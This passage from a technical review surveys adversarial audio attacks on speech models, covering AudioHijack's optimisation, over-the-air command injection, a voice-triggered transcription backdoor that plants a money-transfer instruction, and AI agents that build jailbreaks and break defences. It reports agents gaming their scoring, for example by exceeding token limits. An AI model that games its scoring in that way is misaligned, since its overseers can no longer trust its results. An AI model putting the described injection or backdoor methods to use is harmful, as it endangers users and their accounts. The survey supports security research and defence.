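The instruction is now in the chatbot's own earlier output, and the model tends to act on it. An attacker could make PandaGPT keep mentioning Italy while it discussed a recording, or make LLaVA talk like a pirate about a picture. Both chatbots could still discuss the file's content, so the user would get something like the expected help.

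The user could also read the promise in the first reply, which made the attack easy to spot. Bagdasaryan and colleagues did not limit how audible the perturbation was, always opened with the same request to describe the sound, and gave a few examples without success rates. They showed that the attack was possible on two simple chatbots, but not that it would work with a request the attacker hadn't foreseen.

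### How AudioHijack dictates a reply

AudioHijack, which Chen and colleagues presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026, also aims at the reply. Its program adjusts the recording by gradient descent to reduce

total loss = L_adv + α · L_pen + β · L_att.

L_adv falls as the model becomes more likely to write the attacker's text. L_pen rises as the recording sounds less natural, and L_att rises when the model's attention to the recording is too low. The constants α and β set the balance between the three terms.

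Some models block the gradient that this search needs. They compute a feature vector for each short stretch of sound and replace it with the nearest vector in a fixed list, called the codebook. That vector's position in the list is the audio token. A slight change in the sound usually leaves the token unchanged, so the reply stays the same and the gradient is zero. A larger change makes the token jump to another value. In both cases, the program can't work out from the result how to adjust the sound.

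Chen and colleagues solved this by giving every codebook entry a share in the result. They used a known method, Gumbel-Softmax sampling, which in its standard form gives entry k, at distance dₖ from e, the weight

wₖ = exp((−dₖ + gₖ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((−dⱼ + gⱼ)/τ),

where gₖ is random noise and τ controls how evenly the weights spread. Take a codebook of two entries at distances 1.0 and 1.2, with τ = 1 and no noise. Their weights are 55% and 45%. If a slight change in the sound brings the second entry to a distance of 1.1, its weight rises to 47.5%. The nearest entry is still the first, but the program can tell that it is getting closer to the second. It uses these soft weights only to work out the gradient. To compute the reply it keeps the ordinary hard choice, so it always optimises against the model as users would run it.

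The attacker's ignorance of the request called for a different remedy. Chen and colleagues averaged the loss over a collection of sample requests c, as *IMPERIO* had averaged over rooms:

L_adv = E[ L(M(x̂, c), r) ],

where x̂ is the altered recording and r the reply the attacker wants.

They also intervened in the model's attention. Before writing each token, the model assigns weights to all the earlier tokens, and the weights add up to 1. More weight on the recording therefore means less for everything else, including the user's request. Chen and colleagues noticed that in failed attacks the request had drawn the attention away from the recording. They measured W, the average share that the recording received while the model wrote the attacker's text, and added

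L_att = max(κ − W, 0),

which penalises a recording only while its share is below the level κ.

They compared the two remedies on Voxtral-Mini, a small open model from Mistral AI. Recordings optimised for a single pair of requests, one typed and one spoken, worked on 18% to 65% of new requests, depending on the misbehaviour. Recordings optimised for many requests worked on more than 77%. The attention term added 11 to 33 percentage points to the success rate of the single-pair recordings but only 1 to 14 to that of the others, so most of the improvement seems to have come from the variety of requests. Attention to the recording also rose during optimisation without the attention term. High attention may therefore be partly a result of a successful attack, although deliberately raising it clearly helps.

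### A perturbation that resembles an echo

Adding a perturbation to a recording puts energy into frequencies where the recording was quiet, and people tend to hear this as electronic noise. AudioHijack uses convolution instead, the operation by which a room adds echoes. It divides the recording into short frames and gives each frame xₖ its own artificial impulse response δₖ:

x̂ₖ = xₖ ∗ δₖ.

Convolution strengthens or weakens the frequencies that a frame already contains, so it can't put hiss into a band where the frame has no sound. The search starts from the impulse response of a real room, δ₀, and the penalty

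L_pen = |x̂ − x ∗ δ₀|

keeps the result close to the way the recording would sound in that room. The program blends the frames where they meet and restores the original loudness. A listener who notices a difference may put it down to where somebody made the recording.

On five of the models, AudioHijack's altered recordings had average signal-to-noise ratios of 28.6 to 30.1 decibels, compared with 22.2 to 27.2 for the better of two additive methods. Chen and colleagues measured AudioHijack's ratios against a copy of the recording that already had the room's echo in it. This sensibly isolates the perturbation, but it leaves out the echo that the attack adds to a dry recording. For speech, a program that predicts how people would rate sound quality gave AudioHijack 3.16 on a scale that ends at about 4.5, compared with 2.23 for the better additive method. Those scores show a real improvement,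 but they don't establish that nobody can hear the change, and Chen and colleagues ran no listening test.

### Results on 13 open models

Chen and colleagues tested 13 open models with about 2 to 9 billion parameters, including Qwen2-Audio, GLM-4-Voice and Kimi-Audio. They looked for six kinds of misbehaviour: claiming to hear nothing, refusing the user's request, stating falsehoods, passing on a phishing link, adopting a strange persona and misusing tools.

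For the five kinds that need no tools, the researchers chose ten replies and tried each on every model with 100 requests not used in the optimisation, for a total of 13,000 trials. The attacker's exact words appeared in an average of 89% to 95% of replies, depending on the misbehaviour. Three language models acting as judges rated 84% to 94% of replies, each taken as a whole, as showing the intended misbehaviour. Some replies contained the attacker's words without showing the misbehaviour. For instance, VITA-Audio and Llama-Omni scored slightly lower on falsehoods because they were more likely to correct the false statement in later responses.

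The paper's headline range of 79% to 96% covers all six kinds of misbehaviour. Both figures come from the tool tests, which involved three models, so neither is an average over all 13.

SpeechGPT was the exception. The attacker's words appeared in 23% to 57% of its replies, and the misbehaviour followed in only 15% to 42%. It has 1,000 audio tokens, while the two other models that rely entirely on such tokens have more than 16,300 each. Chen and colleagues think having so few tokens gives the search too few options, because many small changes in the sound produce the same token. This is plausible, but SpeechGPT also differs from the other two in other ways, and three models are too few to establish the cause.

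The attack also worked less often in longer recordings. Chen and colleagues altered 15 seconds of recorded company earnings calls to try to make Gemma-3n, the smallest model, claim that it heard nothing. The attack succeeded 97% of the time in one-minute recordings, 76% in five-minute recordings and 58% in ten-minute recordings. As the recording gets longer, the altered section competes with more sound for the model's attention. Doubling the altered section to 30 seconds raised the ten-minute success rate to 89%. The team tested long recordings on only this model and this misbehaviour, so results could be quite different for an hour-long meeting or an attack that has to produce an exact web address.

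### When the reply is an action

Three of the models could use tools: Ultravox-v5, Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral-Mini. Chen and colleagues gave each of them tools for searching the web, downloading a file, listing calendar entries and sending email. They scored an attack as

score = P_i × P_s × P_e.

P_i is the share of trials in which the model called the tool. P_s is the share of those calls with correct syntax, and P_e is the share of the correctly written calls that ran with the right tool and details.

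| Attacker's aim | Ultravox-v5 | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral-Mini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run a web search | 99% | 92% | 96% | 96% |
| Download a file | 100% | 83% | 95% | 93% |
| List the calendar, then email it | 95% | 83% | 59% | 79% |

For the search and the download, the table gives the results of attacks that dictated the tool call itself in its structured format. Attacks that dictated an ordinary sentence announcing the action worked slightly less well, averaging 94% for the search and 84% for the download. The two-step theft had to use a sentence because the content of the email depends on what the calendar returns.

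Voxtral-Mini scored 0.63 × 0.97 × 0.96 = 0.59 on the two-step task. Almost all of the loss came from the first factor, since its calls were nearly always well formed and correct once it made them. The model often stopped to ask the user for confirmation before sending the email, which counted as a failure. The trials had no user to answer, and some real users would presumably have said yes. Voxtral-Mini had written the attacker's sentence in 89% of trials, so the hidden sound controlled its words far more often than its actions. Ultravox-v5, which rarely failed to go ahead, scored 0.96 × 1.00 × 0.99 = 0.95.

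Tool calls were also more fragile than other replies when Chen and colleagues made Voxtral-Mini choose its words more randomly. An attacker who wants a chatbot to refuse a request can succeed with many different wordings, but one misplaced character can break a tool call or a link.

### The Microsoft and Mistral tests

Chen and colleagues then sent recordings made using the open versions of Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral-Mini to three commercial services, which they describe as production-grade voice agents. The services were Microsoft Azure's version of Phi-4-Multimodal, Mistral's Voxtral-Mini, and Mistral's larger Voxtral-Small, which has the same sound encoder as Voxtral-Mini but a different language model, with 24 billion parameters.

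| Misbehaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal (Azure) | Voxtral-Mini (Mistral) | Voxtral-Small (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming to hear nothing | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refusing the request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| Stating falsehoods | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Passing on a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopting a persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misusing tools | 58% | 65% | 41% |

The first two services run the models used to build the attack, or close relatives of them. Voxtral-Small is the harder test, and the phishing attack mostly failed on it, probably because a link has to be exact. Tool misuse still succeeded 41% of the time, even though the attack was not optimised on that model. This is much higher than transfer between older speech recognisers would suggest, likely because of the shared sound encoder. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that transfer between different families of models remains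 insufficient.

For each misbehaviour, Chen and colleagues sent 50 trials that had already worked on the local model, so these percentages don't measure the chance that a fresh attack would succeed. An attacker can also test recordings locally and keep the ones that work. But each trial pairs a recording with a user's request, so the selection may also have favoured easy requests, which an attacker can't choose.

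The researchers sent audio to each service through its programming interface and supplied the same tool definitions they had used locally. The services made unauthorised searches and downloads and sent unauthorised emails. A company's finished product might limit those tools, check the address of an email or show the user what it was about to do.

### What the press reported

Chen and colleagues gave every model its audio as a file. They played nothing through a loudspeaker and attacked no phone or smart speaker, and they list the lack of tests on real devices among their limitations. Two press accounts described situations that they did not test. Futurism opened its account with a YouTube video or podcast hijacking a smart speaker or a phone's assistant while playing in the background, and Inc. Russia told its readers that playing ordinary media near a device was enough for an attack.

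Room acoustics could be a serious obstacle to AudioHijack when the audio is played aloud, because its perturbation is a carefully chosen pattern of echoes and the room's own echoes alter that pattern. An attacker might be able to allow for this by optimising over many rooms, but the AudioHijack experiments don't show whether that would work. The tests are much more realistic for uploaded recordings, because a user who asks a model about a downloaded podcast supplies the audio as a file, just as in the tests.

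Futurism also called the sound "completely undetectable to the human ear", although nobody had tested this with human listeners. CyberInsider was more careful and wrote "nearly imperceptible". In Poland, Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy alarmują. Niesłyszalne polecenia mogą manipulować sztuczną inteligencją* attributed the attack to frequencies that people can't hear. Ultrasonic attacks such as DolphinAttack work that way, but AudioHijack reshapes frequencies already in the recording, most of which are audible. The same article said the attack carried over to closed commercial systems without difficulty, although success rates there ranged from 14% to 98%. It also described existing defences as useless, although one detector in the study did well until the attacker adapted to it.

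Meng Chen, the lead author, told IEEE Spectrum that preparing a signal takes half an hour. This matches the 32 minutes the program took for a one-minute recording and the smallest model, on two data-centre graphics cards. A ten-minute recording took 107 minutes. Futurism correctly reported the main restriction, which is that the attacker needs the model's parameters.

The researchers had told Microsoft and Mistral about the problem before publication. Mistral did not answer IEEE Spectrum's request for comment. Microsoft said the study, which examined "controlled, direct interactions with the model itself", helps it make its models more resilient. It added that developers usually build models into applications, and that it offers them tools and guidance for adding further layers of protection. Microsoft described the tests accurately, but it leaves the protection to each developer and didn't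 name a measure that would have stopped the attack.

### Commands spoken over a live user

Two months after the symposium, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Piggybacking on Perception*, studied a situation closer to the one in the press reports. Their attacker has no access to the model and plays a command while the user is talking to an agent. They used ultrasound, distorted speech, and speech that the user might hear but not understand, such as a dialect, a foreign language or very fast talking. They did not optimise the sound against any model. Each command opened with a phrase that resembled a system notice, so that the agent would treat it as a new task.

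Adding spoken instructions to a recording had failed on PandaGPT in 2023. By 2026 many models could follow speech, and this crude method worked. Across 11 models and ten kinds of sound, agents in a simulated environment followed the injected command 49% of the time on average. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the most vulnerable, at 69%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the least, at 27%. Some of Flash-Lite's apparent resistance was probably a failure to understand, since it completed only 42% of ordinary requests without an attack, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro.

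The kind of sound made an even larger difference. Whispered commands succeeded 6% of the time, foreign-language commands 72%, and ultrasonic commands 82%, the highest rate. But the usual audio format for speech models can't hold ultrasound, so the ultrasonic figure presumably depends on how the benchmark simulates a microphone.

In tests with real loudspeakers half a metre from the device, the average success rate fell from 69% when the loudspeaker faced the device to 28% when it was at right angles. Across three models and four distances between two and five metres, foreign-language commands worked in 10 of the 12 combinations. Liu and colleagues present those 12 results as individual cases, not as success rates.

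They also had 20 volunteers from their own laboratory ask a commercial Doubao AI phone about the weather and a travel route while equipment injected commands. The phone carried out about 60% of the ultrasonic commands, and few volunteers noticed them. The volunteers often noticed the distorted sounds. They also heard the dialect commands but tended not to understand them, though that would depend on who was in the room. In a separate demonstration, the phone texted the attacker a link to its user's live location.

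A victim might still become suspicious if the agent fails to do what they asked. In the simulated tests, the agents completed the user's own request 76% of the time without an attack and 25% with one. AudioHijack hides an optimised perturbation in a file, while the commands in *Piggybacking on Perception* reach a real phone through the air but are often audible. Neither group of researchers played a perturbation optimised against an audio-language model through a loudspeaker.

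### A backdoor that responds to one person's voice

In October 2026, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues at Imperial College London reported an attack that alters the model instead of the sound. In *You Are the Trigger*, they assume that the attacker can fine-tune a speech model before the victim uses it, perhaps as a dishonest supplier or employee. The attacker does nothing after that. The model transcribes other people normally but changes the transcript when one particular person speaks.

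This is possible because a speech model's internal features carry traces of who is talking, even though a transcript doesn't. Krčo and colleagues first strengthened those traces by training the model on

L = L_ASR + λ · L_spk,

where L_ASR is the usual transcription loss, L_spk measures how badly the model identifies the speaker, and λ sets the balance. They then trained it on the target's speech with false transcripts, mixed with other people's speech and correct ones. The target in the main experiment was the actress Judi Dench. Two minutes of her real speech were enough, with another 18 minutes from a voice-cloning program. They tested the result on real recordings from sessions they had not used in training.

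| Altered model | Planted phrase appears when the target speaks | Planted phrase appears when others speak |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper medium | 90.2% | 1.7% |
| Parakeet (Nvidia) | 97.0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 77.4% | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 92.4% | 3.8% |

The last column uses recordings from VoxCeleb2, which also supplied the target's voice. On a different collection, FLEURS, the altered audio-language models produced the planted phrase for other people often enough to reveal the alteration. The smaller Qwen model did so for 26% of these recordings, on average over three training runs that varied widely, and the larger one for 19%. Whisper medium never produced the phrase for other people on FLEURS, but its word error rate there doubled from 6.7% to 13.2%, which a careful customer could notice.

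Krčo and colleagues then made the altered model add an instruction to transfer $5,000, which appeared in 96.9% of the target's transcripts. They passed the transcripts to agents running on GPT-4o and three Claude models in a simulated bank, and the agents made the transfer in up to 87.5% of cases. The agents received each transcript as the user's own message, so little indicated that the instruction came from someone else. Unlike this backdoor, AudioHijack puts its text into the model's reply.

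The backdoor's success depends a good deal on the target's voice. Antipov (2026), in *Вы сказали «привет», а ИИ услышал «переведи $5000»*, reports that success on Whisper medium fell to between about 50% and 68% for other targets, and that the researchers tried only five voices. Unlike with AudioHijack, a filter that looks for perturbations would find nothing, because the victim's speech is genuine. But the fault is in the model's parameters, so further training on clean recordings can remove it. Antipov reports that such training cut the backdoor's success on Whisper medium to 2.3% at most, though Qwen2.5-Omni retained much more of the behaviour. AudioHijack works on models that nobody has tampered with, so a company that checks its supplier and retrains the model on its own recordings could remove the backdoor and still be vulnerable to the hidden sound.

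## Experiments in which AI agents design the attack

Researchers designed all the optimised attacks described so far. In AudioHijack, a program adjusted the sound, but Chen and colleagues had first worked out how to pass a gradient through the step that converts sound into tokens from a fixed list, and how to keep the model's attention on the recording. Since 2025, several groups have used images and text to test whether an AI agent can do this design work too.

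### What the designer contributes

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, did the work by hand. They attacked eight defences for agents that read emails, reviews and other text from strangers. Most of their attacks used a known algorithm, which looks for a string of characters that makes the agent call the attacker's tool when it stands next to the attacker's instruction. Some of the defences put a detector in front of the agent, so the string had to fool both. Where the detector was a language model that split text into tokens in the same way as the agent, Zhan and colleagues had the algorithm minimise

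L = α · L_attack + (1 − α) · L_detect,

where L_attack falls as the agent becomes more likely to call the tool, L_detect falls as the detector becomes more likely to let the text through, and α sets the balance. Another detector, a model trained to recognise injections, split text differently, so the algorithm alternated between the two aims, one step at a time. That detector had caught 61% of the original attacks. It caught 1% of the new ones on one agent and 10% on the other.

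The new attacks defeated all eight defences, succeeding more than half the time. The tests covered 100 cases and two agents built on small open models, and the attackers had full access to the agent and the defence. On the agent built on Llama 3, the original attacks had worked only 9% of the time with no defence, so improving the attack changed the success rate far more than any of the defences did.

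An AI agent that takes over this job reads the defence's code, writes an attack program, runs it, reads the score, revises the program and repeats. This loop needs a score that a program can compute. Attacks usually have one, because a program can check whether a classifier mislabelled a picture or an agent called a tool.

### Breaking published image defences

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, March 2025) tested whether AI agents can design attacks. In each task, the agent receives the code of a defence against adversarial images and has to write a program that defeats it. Human experts have broken more than thirty published defences of this kind, so the task is hard but reasonable.

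To collect the defences, the researchers started with nearly all of the 612,495 papers posted to a preprint server over ten years. A simple text classifier reduced these to about 10,000 papers on adversarial machine learning, and GPT-4o picked out 1,652 that might describe a defence. The researchers checked these by hand and kept 211 that had public code and differed enough from one another. Most of that code wouldn't run even after a few hours of work, usually because it depended on outdated software or lacked instructions. That left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. For comparison, the researchers added 24 defences from a Google self-study course, which rewrites ideas from the literature in code that is easy to analyse.

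For each defence, the agent gets 1,000 pictures and may change them only slightly. In colour photographs, it may change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. A defence counts as broken if the attack brings its accuracy below half of what it was on unaltered pictures. A defence that normally gets 80% right would therefore count as unbroken at 45%, even though it would be too inaccurate to rely on.

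General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences, so Carlini and colleagues built an agent that works in four stages. First it has to get the defence running, so that it can input a picture and get a probability for each label. Then it has to make the whole computation differentiable, so that it can compute a gradient. Next it tries a single gradient-sign step, as Goodfellow and colleagues did with the panda, to check that the gradient points in a useful direction. Finally, it extends this to an attack with many small steps. The table gives the number of real defences, out of 51, for which each model completed each stage.

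| Model running the agent | Defence runs | Gradient available | One-step attack works | Full attack breaks the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| o1 | 18 | 14 | 9 | 3 |
| o3-mini | 14 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15 | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 | 22 | 13 | 11 |

The agents failed on most defences before they could begin an attack. Even the best agent, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, couldn't convert 20 of the 51 defences into usable form and got no gradient from another 9. It broke half of the remaining 22.

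The gradient step comes closest to an expert's specialist skill. Many defences preprocess images or reject suspicious ones, which can block the gradient or make it misleading without removing the underlying weakness. The attacker then has to find a differentiable substitute. In one case the agent made up a gradient from the sum of the image's pixels, which was technically a gradient but didn't help it find an adversarial example.

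Agents did much better on the course material than on real code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 course defences (75%). Carlini and colleagues give two counts for the same model on real code, 9 of 51 in a chart and 6 of 51 elsewhere. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke fewer course defences (13) but more real ones (11).

Old software explains part of this gap. Sixteen of the real defences use version 1 of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, and no agent broke any of them, because the agents kept calling functions that don't exist in that version. Without those 16, Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of 35, or 31%, still well below its 54% on the course. The other main cause seems to be that the weakness in research code is hidden among many irrelevant lines, while the course code had already isolated it. Giving agents the paper describing a defence made no difference or made results worse, and even a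 published attack on the same defence barely raised the success rate.

The results improved within months. In the conference version of July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the course defences and 30% of the real ones. Several agents combined broke 87% and 37%. Opus 4 looks hardly better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the course defences, but it broke about twice as many real ones, so testing only on tidy exercises can miss most of the progress. In the March tests, an attack cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. An attacker can afford to fail often at that price, but one targeting a particular product can't switch to an easier defence.

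### Improving the attack algorithms

The agents in *Claudini* (2026) had a more general task, which was to write a better attack algorithm instead of breaking one particular defence. The algorithms look for a short string of tokens x that makes a language model write a text t chosen by the attacker. They minimise

L(x) = −Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | c(x) ⊕ t₁ … tᵢ₋₁),

where c(x) is everything the model reads, including x, and p is the probability it gives to the next token of the target. AudioHijack minimises the same kind of loss, but with a sound in place of x. An attacker can nudge a sound sample but can't nudge a word, so with text the gradient only hints at which tokens to swap. Much of the difference between algorithms lies in how they use that hint.

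The researchers gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 the code and results of more than 30 published algorithms. In each round, the agent proposed a new algorithm, wrote the code, tested it within a fixed computing budget and studied the result. Each new algorithm joined the collection, so the agent could build on it later.

The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that labels messages as safe or unsafe. The agent developed its algorithms on a single forbidden request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others. The best published algorithm got 19 of the 40 past the filter (47.5%). The agent worked through 100 versions in each of two runs, and the best versions from the two runs got 30 and 32 requests past the filter (75% and 80%). The researchers chose these versions by their success on the same 40 requests, which slightly inflates their scores, but their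 lead over the published algorithm looks too large to be luck.

In the second experiment, the agent developed its algorithms by practising on three small models, trying to make them write random strings of tokens. Such strings have no meaning to exploit, so only a better search can succeed. The researchers then used the resulting algorithms, without further development, for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore instructions from untrusted sources. The best one succeeded on all 50 test cases, while the best published algorithm reached 82% after automatic tuning of its settings. Agents running on models other than Claude also produced effective algorithms, with one from Kimi K2.6 reaching 100% and one from GPT-5.5 reaching 92%.

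The agents depended heavily on the human work they started with. When Claude had one older algorithm instead of the whole collection, its best loss on the random strings was 2.12 instead of 0.12, even though it could search the internet. Most of the progress came from combining published algorithms and adjusting their settings, and *Claudini* reports no fundamentally new method. The paper calls the results a lower bound, partly because the agent had to run a complete attack to test each idea, while a person would test pieces of one. That may be right, but for now the experiment is better evidence that agents can patiently improve existing methods than that they can come up with original ones.

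The agents also needed supervision. Late in one run, Claude stopped improving the algorithm and began to exploit the scoring, for instance by using more tokens than the rules allowed. This raised its score but not its success on new requests. The GPT-5.5 agent noticed that it could copy the target text into its starting input, and the researchers told it not to. In another run, it looked at the work of a Claude agent on the same computers and tried to build on it, so the researchers stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point.

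### Rewriting a jailbreak program

The *Claudini* algorithms need the target's parameters. At Microsoft, Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026), in *AUTORISE*, gave a coding agent nothing but ordinary query access to its targets. The agent, again running on Claude Opus 4.6, edits a program that writes jailbreaks. After each edit, a fixed test sends the jailbreaks to the target models, and three other language models judge the replies. An attempt succeeds if at least two judges find the reply harmful. The score is

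S = 0.6·r + 0.1·(d + n + c + m),

where r is the success rate, d and n measure how varied and how new the jailbreaks are, and c and m are the shares of harm categories and target models on which they worked. The agent keeps an edit that raises the score and undoes one that doesn't.

To test how much the freedom to write code contributes, Gautam and colleagues ran three versions of the agent against GPT-4.1 for 30 rounds each. Over the last 13 rounds, jailbreaks worked 46% of the time for the version that could change only numerical settings, 64% for the one that could also add written templates, and 79% for the one that could rewrite the whole program. The last two versions were much closer in their best single rounds, at 83% and 85%. Each version was apparently run only once, so chance may explain some of the differences between them.

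They then selected 200 successful jailbreaks and tried them on five models that the agent had not practised on. The average success rate was 40%, compared with 23% for the best of eight existing collections. Much of that 17-point lead comes from GPT-4.1-mini, a close relative of one of the practice models, on which the jailbreaks worked 88% of the time. Without it, the averages are 28% and 19.5%. The jailbreaks worked only 3% of the time on GPT-5.2. The agent developed a second set against two better-protected OpenAI models. On one of them, GPT-5.4, this set worked 12% of the time, compared with at most 1.4% for the older collections.

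Both sets together cost $116 in access fees and took about 15 hours. Few attackers would find that expensive, though criminals who have simpler methods may not need this one.

### Automated search against human attackers

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used both machines and people to attack 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

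The researchers used four kinds of search, all of which propose an input, score it, keep the most promising attempts and try again. Gradient methods calculate which tokens to swap, but the researchers found them unreliable on text. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes attacks, and its parameters are adjusted to favour attacks that score well. Evolutionary search keeps a varied pool of attacks and uses a language model to rewrite some of them in each round. In the fourth kind, people write the attacks. The researchers picked the method they thought most likely to work on each defence, so part of the design remained a human decision.

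The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although most of the defences' developers had reported success rates near zero. MELON, for example, runs an agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool call again, the call probably came from text that a stranger planted. On one model, evolutionary search beat MELON 76% of the time when the attacking model had no information about how MELON worked, and 95% of the time when it had a full description. The same search succeeded 96% of the time against Meta-SecAlign-70B in a test with tools. *Claudini*'s 100% success rate against that model, in a simpler test, therefore shows progress in attack algorithms against a defence that had already failed.

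Some combinations of model and defence held up better. PIGuard, a detector, let 71% of attacks through with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded 75% of the time with no added defence and 47% with a defence called Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues left out defences that set the agent's plan before it reads any outside text, because their attack would necessarily have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. The finding that all 12 defences broke therefore doesn't extend to those defences.

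More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes in a contest held to compare human attackers with the 2025 evolutionary search. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%, with up to 800 queries per scenario. This comparison favours the people, since many of them tried each scenario and the search ran once. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two. The search was therefore about as good as a strong individual but well short of the participants combined.

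Automatic scoring was unreliable here too. Against StruQ, a defence based on training, the attacking model learned to repeat the target phrase over and over, which scored well but showed little about the defence. The researchers therefore checked all the attacks by hand.

### AI attackers in product testing

Developers use automated attackers on their own products before release. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4.5 covers reinforcement-learning attack campaigns of 200 attempts. The security firm Gray Swan also tested the model with adaptive attacks from its Shade platform. In coding tasks, these succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the same figures and reports rates as high as 92% for models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1.

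If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 38% of the time in ten attempts and 99% of the time in 100. The measured rate at 100 attempts is far lower, so this attacker must succeed quickly on some tasks and almost never on others. VentureBeat says OpenAI reported a single-attempt rate for jailbreaks of GPT-5, but such a rate is little help in predicting how often an automated attacker would succeed when it can try hundreds of times.

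*Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) gives later figures from a test with 15 attempts, in which prompt injection succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures may not be comparable with the Opus 4.5 results, but a tenfold difference between products on the same test is large enough to matter to anyone building a voice agent on either one.

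### From pictures and text to sound

AutoAdvExBench used images, and the other experiments used text. None of them shows that an agent can design an attack on a speech system, so for now that conclusion would have to be drawn by analogy.

For attacks on audio files, the analogy is fairly close. Open recognisers such as Whisper come with code and parameters, a program can compare a transcript with the target phrase, and published attacks on speech could give agents a starting collection like the one that helped the *Claudini* agents so much. Sound is also continuous, like pictures, so an attacker can follow the gradient more directly than with text. The likely obstacles are steps like those at which the agents of early 2025 often failed in AutoAdvExBench. For example, Carlini and Wagner had to carry the gradient back through DeepSpeech's preprocessing, and Chen and colleagues had to get it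 through a codebook.

The loop would be much slower over the air, because each test needs a loudspeaker and a real room. Simulating the room is a faster way to score an attack, but Protopopov's tests showed that it is a poor one. Programs also cannot reliably judge whether a sound seems harmless to people. An agent that exploits its scoring, as Claude did, might produce audio that a sound-quality program rates highly but that sounds very odd to a listener.

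### The same agents in defenders' hands

If attackers and developers both use these agents, developers have some advantages. They hold the parameters of their own closed models, so they can run gradient-based attacks that outsiders can't, and can do so before release. *Claudini* argues that nobody should trust a new defence until it has survived such an agent. Nasr and colleagues agree that a defence should withstand automated attacks but don't think this is enough, and they warn developers against building defences to beat one particular attack.

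In Nasr and colleagues' tests, models trained on fixed sets of attacks remained vulnerable to new ones. For image classifiers, the training that has worked generates new attacks throughout, but it protects only against the kinds of attack it includes. Agents could make it easier to produce attacks for this kind of training.

*AutoDojo* (2026) presents an automated attacker for testing defences. It uses a language model to improve a prompt injection with a small number of queries. Its developers tested it against ten defences. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, five of these had kept the success rate of standard attacks close to zero, and AutoDojo achieved some success against all of the five except Progent. The defences that resisted the attacker tended to control the system around the model instead of relying on prompts or filters.

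*APEX* (2026), another defence for agents, tried AutoDojo on the newer model DeepSeek-V4-Flash and found that AutoDojo's attacks did little better than the original ones. It left them out of its reported results because they put too little pressure on a defence to be a useful test. The low success rate alone doesn't show whether DeepSeek-V4-Flash is harder to fool than GPT-4o-mini or whether AutoDojo needs a different approach for the newer model.

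## Tests of defences that inspect or alter the sound

A defence can reject a suspicious recording, remove the perturbation from it, or make the model harder to fool. The defences in this section all work on a recording after the microphone has captured it, unlike SUAD's blocking signal, which disrupts ultrasonic commands inside the microphone. Most did very well against the attacks that existed when they were developed. Far fewer worked against attacks designed specifically to defeat them, for reasons that research on images had shown by 2018.

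### How a defence can hide a weakness without removing it

Suppose a recogniser rounds every sample to the nearest multiple of 256 before transcribing it. Samples of 1,003 and 1,010 both become 1,024, so changing one to the other does not affect the output. The gradient is therefore zero, and an attack program that relies on it stops searching. A perturbation large enough to survive the rounding could still cause a wrong transcription, so the program's failure does not show that the recogniser is secure.

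Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine image defences from one leading conference whose developers claimed they resisted attackers with full access. Seven depended on making the gradient useless. Some used steps like rounding that have no usable gradient, some added randomness, and some passed the picture through such a long computation that the gradient vanished or exploded. Athalye and colleagues got past six of the seven completely and the other partly, within the perturbation limits set by each defence's developers. Accuracy fell to 0% for four of the defences when they were tested on their own.

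Their method for a preprocessing step g, placed before a model f, was to run the step normally when computing the output but to ignore it when computing the gradient:

gradient of f(g(x)) ≈ gradient of f, taken at the point g(x).

This works because a preprocessing step has to leave ordinary inputs almost unchanged, or it would ruin them, so g(x) is close to x. The gradient estimate is slightly wrong at each step, but it points in a useful direction over many steps. AudioHijack's soft weights for audio tokens solve the same problem. For defences that add randomness, Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws, as *IMPERIO* did over rooms.

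The older attacks had failed on these defences because of a fault in the search, so their failure was very weak evidence that no harmful perturbation existed. Athalye and colleagues list several signs of such a fault. One is that an attack still fails when there is no limit on how much it can change the input. Without a limit, an attacker could replace the whole input, so a competent attack should always succeed. This sign appeared in the tests of two well-known speech defences.

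### Checking part of a recording against the whole

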